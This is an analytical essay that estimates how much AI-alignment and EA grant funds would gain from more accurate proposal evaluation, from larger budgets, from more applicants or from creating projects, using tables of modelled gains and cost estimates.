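In *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Claire Zabel (2022) estimates that the best tenth of grants do at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. The estimate covers only grants already above the funding bar, and Zabel's team funded projects that bring people into the field, not alignment research. If the logarithm of value follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, a tenfold gap implies an s of about 0.65. A manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund thought that more than half of their impact came from the best quarter of their grants, which implies an s of at least 0.67.

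Zabel was describing the team's judgements of grants, which can vary more or less than the grants' true values. Suppose the judgements had a correlation of 0.3 with the true values. If the team had already corrected them for error, they would vary much less than the true values, and the real s would be about 2.2. If they were raw impressions, most of their variation would be error, and the real s would be about 0.2. Zabel's remark also covers only funded grants, so the spread among all applicants is probably wider.

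Other evidence points to a wider spread. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers to compare nine grants, and many of them attributed most of the value to a single grant. Before the group discussion, one researcher gave 71% of the total value to a grant of about $430,000, which was far from the largest. Among nine grants of equal size, the best would typically account for about a quarter of the value if s is 0.65 and nearly half if s is 1.5.

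These estimates are shaky. Five of the six researchers first valued the grants by two methods, and the two 90% ranges a researcher gave for the same grant often didn't overlap. The final estimates mostly agreed, but only after an hour of discussion.

US professors at the 90th percentile of their field expected to be 29 to 52 times as productive as those at the 10th, which implies an s of 1.3 to 1.5. Although these figures are for professors rather than projects, 1.5 is a reasonable heavy-tailed case to set beside Zabel's 0.65.

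### The calculation

The following estimate is a new calculation, not a published result. It uses the formula for heavy-tailed values, in which r is the correlation between scores and the logarithm of value.

| Input | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30% | The Long-Term Future Fund's rate in the year to March 2023 |
| Spread of value, s | 0.65 (narrow) or 1.5 (wide) | Zabel's remark; professors' expectations |
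| Present accuracy, r | 0.2 | The middle of the 0.1 to 0.3 that seems likely for alignment |
| Grant size | The same for every proposal | Simplicity |
| Harmful projects | None | The formula can't include them |
| Budget | Fully spent, with or without better evaluation | Simplicity |

The next table shows how much the average funded proposal is worth compared with one picked at random from the same applications.

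| r | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 0.6 | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| 1 (perfect) | 1.83 | 2.78 |

Raising r from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore increase what the fund achieves by 7% with the narrow spread and 14% with the wide one. Doubling r from 0.2 to 0.4 would add 14% or 29%. A fund that already had an r of 0.4, which would be surprisingly good, could gain 13% or 22% by reaching 0.6.

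Even raising r from 0.2 to 0.3 is ambitious. If the fund averages three reviewers with an ICC of 0.3, a fourth would raise r only to 0.21, and an unlimited number would raise it to about 0.27. To reach 0.3, the fund would need a new source of evidence with an r of about 0.23, slightly better than its whole present review process, and with errors unrelated to those of the reviewers. A short paid trial or a call to a former supervisor might qualify, but nobody has measured r for either in alignment.

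### In dollars, after costs

In its busy year, the Long-Term Future Fund had 878 applications and $9.1 million to give. For a fund of that size, going from 0.2 to 0.3 would do as much good as $0.6 million to $1.3 million of its present average grants.

The cost is harder to guess. Sempere's experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of people's time per grant. At four hours per application and $100 an hour, gathering the new evidence would cost $351,000. The money would come from grants near the funding bar, which are worth a little less than the average grant. The net gain would be about 3% with the narrow spread and 11% with the wide one, or roughly $0.3 million to $1 million. A fund that first rejected the hopeless half of its applications would halve the cost and raise the net gain to about 5% or 13%.

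For $1 billion a year in funding, the same improvement would be worth $70 million to $144 million before costs. At Coefficient Giving's 2025 average of about $1.8 million per grant, $1 billion would pay for roughly 570 grants, chosen from 1,900 proposals. Even if the new evidence cost $10,000 per proposal, or $19 million in total, the net gain would be $52 million to $128 million.

But the funders that take general applications expect to give only about $140 million in 2026, so the improvement there would be worth $10 million to $20 million before costs. Better judgement would also help active grantmakers, by an unknown amount.

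Cost matters much more to small funds. Suppose the $9.1 million fund simply paid for a fourth review of every application, at 3.75 hours each and $100 an hour. It would spend $329,000 to gain $75,000 to $155,000. The $1 billion funder would spend about $700,000 on the same change and gain $8 million to $17 million, because a review costs the same whether the grant is for $35,000 or $1.8 million. (A grantmaker's own hour costs a large funder far more, so this argument applies only to outside reviewers.)

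### How much extra money would do the same

A donor could give the fund a larger budget instead of paying for better evaluation. To match a 7% gain, the budget would have to grow by more than 7%, because the fund has already accepted the proposals it likes best. With the wide spread and an r of 0.2, the average funded proposal is worth 1.37 times as much as a random one, but the next in line is worth only 1.12 times as much. The first extra dollar therefore buys 18% less than the average dollar did, and later dollars buy even less.

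| Improvement in r | Gain, narrow spread | Matching budget increase | Gain, wide spread | Matching budget increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7% | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14% | 16% | 29% | 37% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 13% | 16% | 22% | 37% |

The difference is small for a fund with weak reviewers, since the proposals they rank just below the funding cutoff are nearly as good as the ones just above it. The difference grows as reviewers become more accurate. At an r of 0.6 and the wide spread, the next proposal in line is worth half as much as the average funded one.

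In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund gave made-up but representative examples of this decline. With only $100,000 for six months, it would still have paid a highly recommended computer science graduate $55,000 to study new ways advanced models fail. With $7.5 million, it would also have given a junior researcher $58,000 to hire a communications firm to train staff at organisations working on the long-term future. It might also have paid $85,000 to a graduate whose earlier retraining grant had produced no substantial results. At $10 million, its bar for funding would have been lower than at any time in its history.

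Returns can also diminish within a single project. When Open Philanthropy ranked its past grants, it sometimes placed the first million dollars of a grant much higher than the second.

These figures assume that the extra money goes to existing proposals. A bigger budget might attract better applicants, and the Long-Term Future Fund said that with $10 million it might design its own projects instead of lowering its standards as much.

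### Changing the inputs

The next table shows the gain from raising r by 0.1 under different assumptions.

| Case | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| 30% funded, r from 0.2 to 0.3 | 7% | 14% |
| 30% funded, r from 0.1 to 0.2 | 7% | 16% |
| 10% funded, r from 0.2 to 0.3 | 11% | 24% |
| 60% funded, r from 0.2 to 0.3 | 4% | 7% |

The gain depends heavily on the selection rate and only slightly on the starting accuracy. A selection rate of 60% may be closer to the truth for the field as a whole if many proposals that one fund rejects find money elsewhere. The spread of value, s, matters most. At a selection rate of 30%, the gain would be 2% if s were 0.2 and 19% if s were 2.2. These two values of s come from different readings of Zabel's remark, so this uncertainty alone produces a wider range of gains than the whole table shows for a fund that accepts 30%.

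If a tenth of the proposals ask for half of the money, evaluating only those would produce about half of the gain for a tenth of the cost. A $9.1 million fund would therefore lose money by adding a fourth reviewer to every application, but would gain slightly by adding one only to the largest tenth of requests.

**Harmful projects.** The researchers in Sempere's experiment disagreed about how far some grants could have had negative value. Suppose 2% of proposals would each do ten times as much harm as an average harmless proposal does good, and present scores don't distinguish them from the rest. With the narrow spread, a check that caught half of them would add about 12% to what the fund achieves, while raising r from 0.2 to 0.3 on the harmless proposals would add 9%. With the wide spread, the check would add 10% and raising r would add 17%. A fund that thinks ordinary projects are fairly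 similar should therefore prioritize screening for harm.

**Unspent money.** More careful evaluation can slow a fund down. If unspent money were lost for good at the end of the year, leaving 6.5% of the budget unspent would cancel a 7% gain. If the fund could spend that money a year later and achieve 80% as much with it, delaying about a third of the budget would cancel the gain. If a funder already has too few staff to investigate enough proposals to spend its money, as Muehlhauser says of Coefficient, a method that takes more staff time could easily do more harm than good. A method that gave slightly worse judgements in half the time might be an improvement.

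### Better proposals or better choices

A fund can also try to improve its pool of proposals. If the number of applicants doubled and their quality stayed the same, a fund with an r of 0.2 would gain 5% with the narrow spread and 12% with the wide one, a little less than it would gain by raising r to 0.3. Applicants would also spend twice as much time in total writing proposals. If r were already 0.3, the same doubling would add 8% or 19%, because a more accurate fund benefits more from having more proposals to choose from.

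Raising the quality of proposals helps even if reviewers are poor at choosing between them. If clearer guidance made every project 10% more valuable, the fund would achieve 10% more. Hazell quotes Jake Mendel, who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient and spends most of his time writing calls that describe the research he wants, pitching ideas to promising researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. Mendel was responding to the view that grantmakers affect only marginal grants because everyone would fund the excellent ones anyway. Hazell adds that an excellent grant may be obvious only to someone who has spent months in that part of the field, and not to the executive who has to approve it.

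Creating new projects could be worth even more. Stein-Perlman recommends looking for projects worth ten times the funding bar. Moving 1% of a budget from marginal proposals to such a project would increase what the fund achieves by 7% to 8%. To match the gain from the step from 0.2 to 0.3, a $1 billion funder would have to create $8.5 million to $20 million of such projects a year. A $9.1 million fund would need two to five of them, each the size of its usual grant.

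This looks much easier than finding a new source of evidence as good as the whole current review process. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the projects a fund creates are worth ten times the bar. If they are worth 1.5 times the bar, the fund would have to move 15% to 35% of its budget to match the same improvement in evaluation.

Tenfold projects would also be very rare under the narrow spread. Only about one proposal in 27,000 would be worth ten times the bar, compared with about one in 110 under the wide spread. These odds don't rule out frequent successes, because a founder whom a grantmaker recruits for a particular gap may be far better than anyone who applies. Still, anyone who believes that tenfold projects are common should probably also believe in a wide spread of value, which would make better evaluation worth more too.

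Zabel's team chose to create more opportunities and evaluate less because it had come to think that most of what it wanted to fund was above its bar, so more study would rarely change a decision. Zabel considered it a mistake not to have switched sooner. That reasoning holds if the team judged its own grants correctly. Creating projects also takes judgement, and Stein-Perlman thinks the choice between areas matters more than the choice within one. If a grantmaker's r for such choices is also about 0.2, many projects that look ten times as good as an ordinary one at the start will turn out to be ordinary.
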